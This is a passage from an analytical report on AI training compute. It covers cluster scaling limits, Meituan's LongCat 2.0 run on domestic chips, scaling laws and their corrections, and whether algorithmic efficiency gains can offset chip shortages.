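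The noise scale increases as a model improves, so a developer can use more chips late in a run than at the beginning. Larger runs can also use larger batches, but batch size may grow slowly. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph derive a prediction that the useful batch size grows with the sixth root of training compute, so a run with a hundred times the compute could use a batch only about twice as large. Other measurements suggest a different relationship, so this part of the argument is less certain than the rest.

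To use more chips without enlarging the batch, a developer has to give each chip a smaller piece of the work. Small pieces are inefficient even inside a chip. An H100 working at 8-bit precision needs to multiply blocks of about 900 by 900 numbers to keep its calculating units busy. With much smaller blocks, it spends more time fetching data than calculating.

Putting successive layers on successive chips creates another kind of idle time. The last group of chips has nothing to do until the first pieces of text reach it, and the first group then waits for the corrections to come back. With N groups and m pieces of text, the idle share in the simplest schedule is:

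(N − 1) ÷ (N − 1 + m)

Sixteen groups of chips that divide a batch into 16 pieces are idle 48% of the time. With 64 pieces, they are idle 19% of the time, but the pieces are smaller (own arithmetic). Newer schedules can eliminate this idle time by rearranging the calculation, but they need about twice the memory. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider the extra memory negligible in large clusters with plenty of it. It is a more serious problem for a developer whose chips have little memory.

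A developer gets the best results by combining several ways of splitting the work. In a simplified case that considers only network traffic, a cluster with 16 times as many chips should have twice as many copies of the model, twice as many groups of layers and four times as many divisions within each layer. Each of these increases the total data that the chips exchange.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated these effects to find the largest training run that a developer could finish in three months. With H100s and the usual networks, utilisation begins to fall significantly at about 10²⁸ FLOP. Fast specialised links throughout the cluster could raise that threshold to about 10³⁰ FLOP. At about 10³¹ FLOP, delays make the run impossible at any utilisation, because the training steps and the layers within each step must run in sequence, and every message takes some minimum time. More bandwidth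 cannot remove that delay, so a developer would have to find ways to train with larger batches or build models with fewer, wider layers.

A three-month run of 10²⁸ FLOP would occupy about 3.2 million H100s at 40% utilisation and is about 400 times the size of the K3 example (own arithmetic). The limit therefore concerns the richest developers, who might otherwise get past it by spending more. A developer that struggles to assemble 50,000 chips will run out of chips long before it reaches the limit, though a poor network can still waste much of their capacity.

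The simulator is also optimistic by design. It assumes that tokens spread evenly over a model's experts and that each token goes to only one. K3 sends each token to 16 of its 896 experts, which requires more communication. Real clusters should therefore lose efficiency earlier than the simulator predicts.

Later measurements cover much smaller clusters. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (2026) reports a scaling efficiency of around 90% on Aurora, an American supercomputer with Intel chips. The test expanded training of a 220-billion-parameter model from 384 to 12,288 GPU tiles, the separate parts of Intel's chips, so 32 times the hardware did about 29 times the work (own arithmetic). This is encouraging for clusters of that size, but throughput does not measure how much the model learns from each token, which oversized batches reduce.

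Raffi, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) tested up to 2,400 GPUs on several supercomputers in *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy*. Their benchmark sends the messages that training would send but replaces the calculation with timed pauses, which isolates the network's effect. They found that results from a job running alone can be misleading, because other jobs on the same network and the position of a job's chips within it can fundamentally change performance. This is a particular problem for a developer that has to train on whatever capacity is left in a shared cluster.

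Failures also become more frequent as a cluster grows. Since all the chips in a run depend on one another, one broken machine can hold up thousands. If a cluster of 50,000 chips stops once for every hour of work and loses 20 minutes each time, it works 75% of the time. A cluster of 100,000 equally reliable chips would stop twice as often, lose 40 minutes for every hour of work, and work 60% of the time. Doubling the chips would therefore finish the run only 1.6 times as fast (own arithmetic).

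Better engineering can prevent much of this loss. When Meta trained its OPT model several years ago, it could not keep a cluster of 128 machines running for more than a day or two at a time, according to the logbook that Sevilla and colleagues cite. According to *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), Meituan trained an earlier model with 560 billion parameters on more than 20 trillion tokens in less than 30 days, with 98.48% availability. The model's design also lets the chips calculate during more of the time they spend exchanging data.

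### LongCat 2.0

Meituan's LongCat 2.0 is the largest public test of training on Chinese chips. Shen (2026), in *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips*, reported its release on 30 June 2026. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, about the same as DeepSeek's V4 Pro, and activates roughly 48 billion of them per token. Meituan says it trained the model from scratch on more than 50,000 domestic accelerators and more than 35 trillion tokens. This claim is stronger than earlier ones about Chinese chips, many of which concerned further training of a finished model.

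The six-times rule gives a total of 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than half the total in the K3 example. At the rate Tech Buzz China and Cunningham assume for GB300s, 50,000 GB300s would finish such a run in about two days (own arithmetic).

Meituan named memory as the main bottleneck and said that its accelerators had less of it than Nvidia's H800, which has 80 gigabytes. The cluster had 50,000 chips, and about 500 chips with 64 gigabytes each could hold LongCat's parameters and the values that training stores with them, by the rule that Xu and colleagues apply to Llama (own arithmetic). But each chip also needs space for intermediate results and for the data it exchanges with others. If a chip runs out of memory, the developer can divide the model among more chips, which adds communication, or have the chips recalculate results instead of storing them, which adds arithmetic. Both reduce utilisation.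 *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), which describes further training of DeepSeek's V4 models on a large Ascend system, also lists memory pressure and communication between experts among the main bottlenecks.

Meituan adapted both the model and the cluster to these limits. It split the work in six ways, one of them for a 135-billion-parameter block that stores common token patterns and needs little arithmetic. It also grouped the machines into superpods of up to 48, with fast links inside each, and says this layout raised throughput by about 30%.

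The company did not name the chip or its maker, as The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia* notes. But its Chinese announcement, summarised in 杨 (2026), *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布*, mentions HCCL, Huawei's software for communication between chips. That makes an Ascend chip very likely, but outsiders disagree about which one. An analyst in TechRadar's *Chinese DoorDash rival smashes open source record with 1.6-trillion-parameter LLM* suggested the new Atlas 950 systems. xyzlabs, in *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*, describes the 910C as the common guess. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham rule out both because of their memory sizes (128 gigabytes for the 910C and at least 112 for the 950 series) and propose the older 910B, which has 64 gigabytes, or something similar.

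Meituan's chips may still be 910Cs. Its superpods have at most 48 machines, which at eight chips each makes 384, the number of 910Cs that Huawei's CloudMatrix connects. Each 910C has two processor dies with 64 gigabytes of memory apiece. If Meituan counted each die as an accelerator, its statements about memory and superpods would both fit, and the cluster would contain some 25,000 complete 910Cs (own inference). According to eesel AI's *LongCat 2.0*, Meituan's post also mentions "tens of thousands" of superpods. That figure is certainly wrong, because even 10,000 full superpods with eight chips per machine would contain 3.8 million accelerators (own arithmetic).

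Meituan has not disclosed how long the run took, how high utilisation was or how much time it lost to failures. It says only that training needed no rollback to an earlier state, that improvements cut daily failures by more than 70% and that utilisation rose 1.5-fold. It gives no starting figures, so readers cannot calculate the final failure rate or utilisation.

LongCat's training had a disclosed steady throughput of more than one trillion tokens a day. At one trillion, each of the 50,000 accelerators does about 6.7 × 10¹³ useful FLOP per second, less than 9% of a complete 910C's rated speed and about 17% of a single die's (own arithmetic). Tech Buzz China and Cunningham assume 30% utilisation, the figure Huawei reported for a carefully tuned run on about 6,000 Ascends. LongCat's utilisation was considerably lower unless its true throughput was well above one trillion tokens a day, although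 the six-times rule behind this estimate leaves out some of the work the chips did.

At one trillion tokens a day, training on 35 trillion tokens takes 35 days without interruptions. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham arrive at a similar 33 days, or 1.7 million accelerator-days, but they assume that the cluster made progress only 40% to 75% of the time. If that assumption is right, a run at one trillion tokens a day took between 47 and 88 days. If the cluster was as reliable as Meituan reported for LongCat-Flash, the run took about 36 days (own arithmetic).

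*LongCat-2.0*, the model card that Meituan published before the weights, also gives a confusing figure of "millions of accelerator-hours". Five million hours, for example, would require each chip to perform more than 5 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, which is more than an H100 achieves at 40% utilisation. Tens of millions of hours would fit the other disclosures, and the estimate of 1.7 million accelerator-days equals about 41 million hours (own arithmetic).

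No outsider has verified the run. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham judge Meituan's account technically feasible and internally consistent, apart from its omissions. Completing a run also does not guarantee a leading model. Meituan reports that LongCat scored 59.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark, slightly above the 58.6 it gives for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But in third-party tests, LongCat performs closer to smaller models such as Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

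If Meituan's run took about 35 days, it was far shorter than the longest useful run. Even with methods improving threefold a year, an 11-month run on the same cluster would have provided nearly four times the effective compute (own arithmetic). But it would have occupied 50,000 accelerators for most of a year, and a design fault might have gone unnoticed for months.

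## Scaling laws: how capability changes with training compute

A developer that cannot get more chips or train for longer has to train with less compute. Scaling laws estimate how much worse the resulting model will be. They are formulas that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. Each formula assumes that the training methods and the kind of text stay the same, so it describes a single point in time.

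Scaling laws predict a model's loss, which measures how badly it guesses the next token. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2 means the model gave the correct token a geometric mean probability of about 13.5%. A lower loss is better, but even a perfect model would have some loss, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next.

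### The laws of 2020 and 2022

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. They found that loss (L) follows a simple curve in the number of parameters (N), tokens (D) or compute (C), provided that nothing else holds the model back:

L = (8.8 × 10¹³ ÷ N)^0.076

L = (5.4 × 10¹³ ÷ D)^0.095

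L = (3.1 × 10⁸ ÷ C)^0.050

Here C is in petaFLOP-days, each equal to 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. By the compute formula, cutting compute tenfold raises the loss by 12% (own arithmetic). Kaplan and colleagues also concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make its model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text.

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues disputed that advice. After training more than 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters, they concluded that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate, so ten times the compute calls for about 3.2 times as many of each. They tested this by training Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same compute as their earlier model Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla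 scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, over seven points more than Gopher.

Later studies attributed the disagreement mostly to technical choices. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), these include how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters and tuned the training of small models. The same study altered the Chinchilla analysis in several ways and found that Chinchilla's advice still held.

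Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their runs in one formula:

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. The middle term is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and the last is the loss added by having a limited amount of text.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the original constants were wrong. They reconstructed 240 of the training runs from the colours of a published chart and fitted the formula again. One of the 2022 study's lead authors confirmed that the original fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected constants give an optimal ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the 20 used for Chinchilla itself, whereas the old ones gave about 70.

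| | E | A | B | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, before rounding | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 410.7 | 0.3392 | 0.2849 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 2085.43 | 0.3478 | 0.3658 |

### What a tenfold cut does to the loss

A developer with C FLOP can choose any combination of parameters and tokens for which 6 × N × D = C. A slightly larger model reduces the parameter penalty but leaves compute for less text, which increases the data penalty. At the best combination the two effects cancel out:

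α × A ÷ N^α = β × B ÷ D^β

The two penalties therefore keep the same ratio at every budget, so they must shrink at the same rate as compute grows. If N grows as C^a, then D grows as C^(1−a), and equal rates require αa = β(1 − a). Solving this gives a = β ÷ (α + β). The reducible loss, which is the part above the floor, then follows:

L − E ∝ C^(−αβ ÷ (α + β))

The exponent αβ ÷ (α + β) is 0.155 with the original constants and 0.178 with the corrected ones. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to runs on a different collection of web text, and its constants give 0.176. A tenfold cut in compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^0.155 to 10^0.178, an increase of 43% to 51%, and halving the compute raises it by 11% to 13% (own arithmetic).

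These figures assume that the developer shrinks the model and the text together. With the corrected constants, that raises reducible loss by about 51% when compute falls to a tenth. The increase is about 65% if the developer cuts only the text, and 63% if it cuts only the model (own arithmetic).

Many developers choose an unbalanced run on purpose. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. A smaller model trained on more text takes less compute to run afterwards. For example, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, about the size of LongCat 2.0's, could train a model with 310 billion parameters, all active, on 5.4 trillion tokens, or one with 48 billion parameters on 35 trillion tokens. The smaller model would have 23% more reducible loss, as if the developer had lost two thirds of its training compute,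 but would need only about a sixth of the arithmetic for each token it generates (own arithmetic). A developer short of chips for serving may prefer the smaller model.

A cut in training compute raises total loss by a far smaller percentage than reducible loss. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the corrected formula predicts a total loss of 1.91, of which only 0.09 is reducible. Cutting compute tenfold raises total loss by 2.5%, to 1.96, and lowers the average probability of the correct token from 14.8% to 14.1%. With the original constants, total loss rises by 3.4% (own arithmetic). At 10²⁰ FLOP, within the range that Kaplan and colleagues studied, the corrected formula predicts a rise of about 15% for the same tenfold cut, close to their 12%. Their law has no minimum loss, so it predicts 12% at every scale.

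The formula is an extrapolation at the scale of today's runs. The floor has a standard error of 0.03, about a third of the reducible loss at 10²⁵ FLOP. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the formula on larger runs than those used to fit it and found that its errors grew with the difference in compute. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that the relation bends slightly as models grow. The fitting procedure also begins from a grid of starting values that *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) calls entirely heuristic. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends treating any scaling law as a local empirical model, because the slope can differ from one range to another. The constants also come from models that use all their parameters for every token, which LongCat and Kimi K3 do not. The 43% to 51% estimate is therefore reasonable for a moderate cut, but less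 reliable for predicting the loss of a particular frontier model.

### From loss to capability

A fall from 14.8% to 14.1% in the probability of the right token sounds negligible, but many tasks require a long series of correct tokens. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, describe this with a simple model. If L is now the reducible loss and a task requires T correct tokens in a row, the chance of success is:

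success rate = e^(−L × T)

A tenfold cut in compute multiplies L by about 1.5, which raises the success rate to the power of 1.5 (own arithmetic):

| Success rate before the cut | After a tenfold cut |
|---|---|
| 99% | 98.5% |
| 90% | 85% |
| 50% | 35% |
| 10% | 3% |
| 1% | 0.1% |

A user with easy tasks would hardly notice the weaker model, while a user with very hard tasks would find that it fails at most of those the stronger model could do. The same cut in training compute can therefore look trivial on one test and severe on another.

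In this model, once errors are rare, halving the error rate requires halving the reducible loss. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that this takes about 90 times as much training compute. With the corrected constants, it takes about 49 times as much (own arithmetic).

This step from loss to capability is the weakest in the argument. The formula treats every token as equally important and every error as independent and final. But many wrong tokens do no harm, one wrong digit can ruin a calculation, and a coding agent can run its program and try again if it fails. The loss also measures prediction of ordinary text, most of which has little to do with any given task. Further training on mathematics or programming can make a model much better at those subjects without improving its predictions of web pages. Two models with the same loss can therefore differ widely in what they can do.

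### How much compute explains in benchmark scores

Benchmark scores can be compared directly with training compute, without going through loss. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), an MIT study, does this for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It uses scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and converts each one into log-odds, ln(score ÷ (1 − score)). On this scale, going from 90% to 95% counts as more progress than going from 50% to 55%. The study then uses a regression to separate the effect of compute from the effects of release period and developer.

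Ten times the training compute raised the log-odds of a model's score by 0.79. By that estimate, a tenfold cut would lower a score from 85% to 72%, or from 50% to 31%. For the larger half of the models from major developers, the effect was 0.47, so the same cut would lower a score from 85% to 78% (own arithmetic).

The regression explains 53% of the variation in scores and leaves 47% unexplained. Compute accounts for 32%, and the developer and release period together for about 21% (own arithmetic). Among the 122 models from major developers, compute explains 45%. Compute does not explain more of the variation across all 809 models partly because many of them are adapted versions of the same base model. On the leaderboard that supplied most of the data, 770 entries derive from only 211 base models. Versions of one base model have almost the same training compute, so something else must explain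 why their scores differ.

Models trained with the same amount of compute can differ widely in capability. Mertens and colleagues compared major developers' models, controlling for developer and release period. A model at the 10th percentile of compute efficiency would have needed 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th. On a mathematics benchmark, the factor was 186. By this measure, the quality of a model's design can matter more than a tenfold cut in compute. But some of the spread must come from training aimed at the tested subject and some from errors in the compute figures, so 41 is probably too high for general ability.

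Compute matters more among the very best models. The top score in the sample rose from 30.2% for Meta's Llama 2 70B to 84.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. Mertens and colleagues divide that gain as follows:

| Source of the gain | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Methods shared across the industry | +0.7 |
| The developer's own know-how | +0.3 |
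| Factors specific to the model | −1.3 |

Compute alone would have produced more than the whole gain. Mertens and colleagues conclude that a developer's "secret sauce" mainly helps it build small, efficient models, and that scale drives performance at the frontier. They attribute 77% of Llama 2 70B's score and 88% of GPT-4.5's to compute. These shares break down a single model's score using the regression, while the 32% describes differences among all 809 models, so the figures do not contradict each other.

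The conclusion depends heavily on GPT-4.5's training compute, which OpenAI has not published. The analysis uses an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which looks too high. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each new GPT generation had been about a hundred times larger than the last, and continuing that trend would have taken GPT-5 to 10²⁷. GPT-4.5 came before GPT-5 and should have needed less. If its true figure were a tenth of the estimate, compute would account for 2.1 of the 2.5. Also using the smaller effect found among large models would reduce this to 1.3, or about half (own arithmetic). Mertens and colleagues did repeat the analysis without the outside estimates and still found compute to be the main factor. Compute seems to explain at least half of frontier progress in this period, but 88% is too precise.

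Newer models also tend to have both more compute and better methods, which makes the two hard to separate. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, shows that recent models outperform older ones trained with the same amount. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which sets out the method behind Epoch AI's overall capability score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, deals with this by comparing models within families that share a training recipe. It assumes:

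capability = k × log(compute) + b

Comparing models within a family gives k, the effect of compute when methods are held constant. Any remaining difference between families is included in b. The main analysis leaves out distilled models because they are trained on the output of larger models, and so benefit from compute outside their own training runs. On this scale, a tenfold cut in compute lowers the score by the same number of points for a small model as for a large one. Epoch AI found that the index has a median correlation of 0.90 with the benchmarks it combines, so it summarizes them well, although the correlation is as low as 0.46 for some benchmarks.

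### Do diminishing returns make lost compute matter less?

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that a large lead in compute will eventually bring little advantage. It compares a leading developer, whose spending on training grows about 3.6-fold a year, with a "meek" one that never spends more than $1,000. Each year, better chips give both developers 1.4 times as much compute per dollar, and better methods make that compute 2.8 times as effective. The loss of each developer's model follows a scaling law with an exponent of 0.155.

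The gap between the two losses peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years, then falls to 0.09 after ten, even though the leader is by then spending more than 300,000 times as much (own arithmetic). The gap narrows because both losses are approaching the same floor, and the leader has less left to gain. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports a similar pattern in MMLU-Pro scores. At the top of its fitted curve, each further tenfold increase in compute adds only one or two percentage points.

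A small difference in loss near the limit can still matter a lot. In the same example, the meek developer's reducible loss is about 1.9 times the leader's when the gap peaks, and about seven times after ten years (own arithmetic). If errors are proportional to reducible loss, the meek model makes about seven times as many mistakes after ten years. This hardly matters for a task that both models almost always complete, but it matters a lot for an agent that has to work for days without a fatal error.

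Fogelson and colleagues, who include all three researchers who made the original argument, have since qualified it along these lines. They prove that the gap always closes on a measure with an upper limit, such as a percentage score, provided the measure never falls as compute grows. On a measure without a limit, under mild conditions, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than log(log(compute)), which is extremely slow. The length of task that a model can complete at a fixed success rate has no upper limit. If a task consists of n independent steps and each fails with a small probability ε, the longest task a model can complete at success rate q has about −ln(q) ÷ ε steps. Halving the error rate doubles that length, however rare errors already are.

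A chess program on a cheap phone can beat the world champion, so the strongest engine has no advantage over it against human opponents, though it can still beat the phone. Relative strength can also matter when AI developers compete for the same customers or contracts, where a slightly better model can be worth as much as a far better one.

There is little empirical evidence for convergence. Gundlach and colleagues found that the best models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had been catching up with the best models overall. But a model that is cheap to use may have been very expensive to train, so this is weak evidence that developers with few chips are catching up. When they used parameter counts as a rough substitute for training compute, the gap appeared constant or growing.

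Fogelson and colleagues conclude that export controls that deny a rival compute only delay it in reaching any fixed level of ability, as long as its hardware and methods keep improving. On measures of ability with no upper limit, the controls can preserve a lasting gap. That seems right, but their mathematics describes only the eventual outcome. The delay may be long, and diminishing returns do little to help a developer that has to sell its model next year.

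### GPT-5 and compute outside pretraining

The scaling laws above describe pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. Developers are spending more and more compute on post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, and on letting the finished model reason for longer before it answers. Pretraining compute alone is therefore an increasingly poor guide to a model's capability.

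Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, whereas each earlier GPT generation had used more than the one before. GPT-4.5 had been disappointing for its size. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told the publication Transformer that he believed OpenAI considered it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. OpenAI then focused on expanding post-training instead of building an even larger base model.

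Despite this change, Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably used more compute in total once experiments are included, because OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Before the release of GPT-6, Epoch AI also predicted that OpenAI would return to larger training runs once it learned how to expand post-training productively. A developer short of chips might therefore protect the quality of its next model by shrinking the pretraining run, but only if it has enough compute for post-training and for the experiments that make it work.

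The regressions on training compute mostly do not capture this change. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models because they had no data on the compute those models use while answering. When they included the ten models, training compute accounted for less of the progress at the frontier but remained the largest factor. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their argument holds for reinforcement learning. A model that learns from its own attempts can acquire skills that human text does not contain, so the floor on error in predicting that text may not limit the model.

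Extra reasoning also has diminishing returns. A common method is to have the model make several attempts and keep one that passes a check. Fogelson and colleagues describe its success rate after k attempts with the formula:

ln(success rate) ≈ a × k^b

Both a and b are negative. If b is −0.5, for example, a model that solves half its tasks on the first attempt solves 71% with four attempts, 84% with 16 and 92% with 64 (own arithmetic). The method works only if there is a way to recognise a correct answer, such as a test suite for a program.

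Longer reasoning can make up for some missing training compute, but every request then takes more compute. Gundlach and colleagues adopt an assumption from earlier work that a model trained with half the compute performs equally well if it uses twice as much to answer. If this is true, a developer that made this trade could handle only half as many requests with the same serving chips.

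## Whether better methods can make up for missing chips

A developer with less compute can try to get more out of it by improving its model designs, training methods and data. Such improvements let a model reach the same performance with less calculation, which researchers call a gain in algorithmic efficiency. After the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, many commentators concluded that strong AI does not need huge numbers of advanced chips. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, rejects that conclusion.

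The argument that better methods can make up for missing chips depends on four premises. The methods must produce large gains, and they must work for a developer whose training runs are small. That developer must be able to discover them without much compute. If it wants to keep up with richer rivals, it must also benefit more from the same discoveries than they do.

### How large the gains are

Researchers usually express the gain from better methods as the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. The best-known estimate, a factor of three, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). They adapted Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, which predicts loss from parameters and tokens, so that each parameter and token counts for more each year, and fitted it to language models from 2012 to 2023. The estimate covers only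 pretraining, and a later recalculation gives it a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64.

This approach assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Anson Ho, the first author, calls that assumption clearly false in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He reports a critic's calculation that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses benchmark scores instead of loss. In its equation, capability = k × log(compute) + b, a higher b means that a model performs better than its compute alone would predict. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of:

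yearly gain = e^(Δb ÷ k)

Among frontier models, excluding distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year. With k at 0.168, the gain is about sixfold a year. The estimate of k is weak because only three model families, all versions of Meta's Llama, had enough data to measure it. Two of them imply gains of four and five times a year, while the third implies twenty. A lower k implies that compute contributes less, so better methods account for more of the same progress. The full range for the gain is 1 to 50 times a year.

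The highest estimates describe catch-up, the fall in compute needed to match a level that another model has already reached. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, covers models released between 2023 and 2025. For each capability level, it draws a line through the models that reached it with less compute than any before them. The median line implies that the compute needed falls by a factor of 16 a year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement implies a factor of about 60. The author forecast a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

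Trend lines drawn through so few models can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with a fifth of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. At that monthly rate, the compute needed to reach a given performance would fall by a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million, in a year. Ho's best guess is that efficiency across all stages of training improves about tenfold a year, and he expects to keep revising that figure.

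| Estimate | Yearly gain | What it measures | Time until a tenth of the compute is enough (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 3 (1.5 to 64) | Pretraining, by loss | 25 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 (1 to 50) | Frontier models, by benchmark scores | 15 months |
| Epoch AI, personal guess | 10 (2 to 50) | All training, including post-training | 12 months |
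| MIRI | 16 to 60 | Catch-up to levels already reached | 7 to 10 months |

A developer short of chips is usually trying to catch up, but the catch-up figures in the last row include gains that depend on other developers. A model trained on a larger model's output looks very efficient because the estimate leaves out the larger model's compute. Developers may also tune newer models to the benchmarks, which exaggerates progress.

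OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as the company's earlier GPT-3 but scores much higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. From this and similar models, Epoch AI estimates a more modest gain of two to five times a year. The evidence is poor, but most of it points to a gain of several times a year, which is large enough to support the first premise.

Post-training is the least understood part. Epoch AI lists an estimate that early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did as well on some science and mathematics tests as if they had been trained with ten times the compute. However, these models use more compute for every answer.

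### Gains that grow with compute

A single yearly figure suggests that every developer saves the same percentage of compute. To test this, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed innovations from a small modern model one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most innovations cut compute by less than a factor of two. Together with the switch in basic design from the LSTM to the transformer, they cut it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings gives 21.7, so the savings partly overlap.

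An LSTM reads text in order and keeps a running summary. The transformer, introduced in 2017 and now the basis of nearly all large language models, lets each token draw directly on earlier ones. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss of 2.5.

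This happens whenever two methods follow scaling laws with different exponents. Suppose that the reducible loss of the old method falls as C^(−p) and that of the new one as C^(−q), where C is compute and q is larger than p. To match a run of C FLOP with the new method, the old one needs compute proportional to C^(q ÷ p). The saving is therefore:

saving ∝ C^(q ÷ p − 1)

If q is 1.4 times p, for example, every tenfold increase in compute makes the saving 2.5 times larger (own arithmetic). If p and q are equal, the saving is the same at every scale, as was nearly the case for the design changes made to transformers after 2017.

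Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these trends to a run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for 2023, and estimated a total saving of about 3,360-fold since 2012. The switch to transformers contributes a factor of 352, and the move from Kaplan's balance of parameters and text to Chinchilla's contributes 3.7. Both changes help more in larger runs, and together they make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total saving could be only about 20-fold, or roughly 1.3 times a year (own arithmetic).

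A developer short of chips gains less from better methods than the yearly figures suggest. The compute of notable models has grown about fourfold a year, so part of the measured progress came from using a few existing ideas at ever larger scale. A developer whose compute stays the same misses that part. The measured gain also depends on the reference model. As transformers with a mixture-of-experts design get larger, their efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by about 63% a year, but they stay about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so their yearly gain by that comparison is zero.

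The extrapolation is fragile because the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the study extends their trend by about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues found that the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain if the gap between the exponents is 25% larger or smaller. But the study doesn't cover reinforcement learning or innovations since 2023, and it relies on other research for the effect of better data.

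Better data may help a small developer more than better model designs. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. In runs of 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and the newer designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together they improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold in total (own arithmetic).

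That is well below the usual estimate of three times a year, but Patel and Han think much of the value of newer designs doesn't show up in small runs. Many of those designs prevent failures that occur only in large runs, or limit memory use and data movement. Careful filtering of text, by contrast, may help small models most, because they have less capacity to waste on poor material.

A developer with small training runs can therefore still gain a lot from good data and from refinements that work at any scale, but it gains less from the changes that contributed most to past progress. Data can also be expensive, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on it, according to Epoch AI. Most of the collections that Patel and Han tested are selections from the same web crawl, which developers cannot refine forever.

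### Experiments also need chips

Developers find better methods mainly by testing them. Epoch AI estimates that such experiments used most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. A chip shortage can therefore slow the search for methods meant to relieve it.

More or better researchers might make up for some of the missing experiments by choosing them more carefully. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how far this is possible. They use a standard economic formula in which research compute K and labour L produce research effort:

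effort = (γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ)^(1 ÷ ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Here γ is the weight of compute, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute, but if it is below 1, compute sets a limit that no amount of labour can overcome.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, from staff numbers, wages and computing costs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their 27 observations each cover one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. As computing became cheaper relative to wages, the companies used much more of it per employee. In the simplest version of the model, this gives a σ of 2.58, which makes compute and labour good substitutes.

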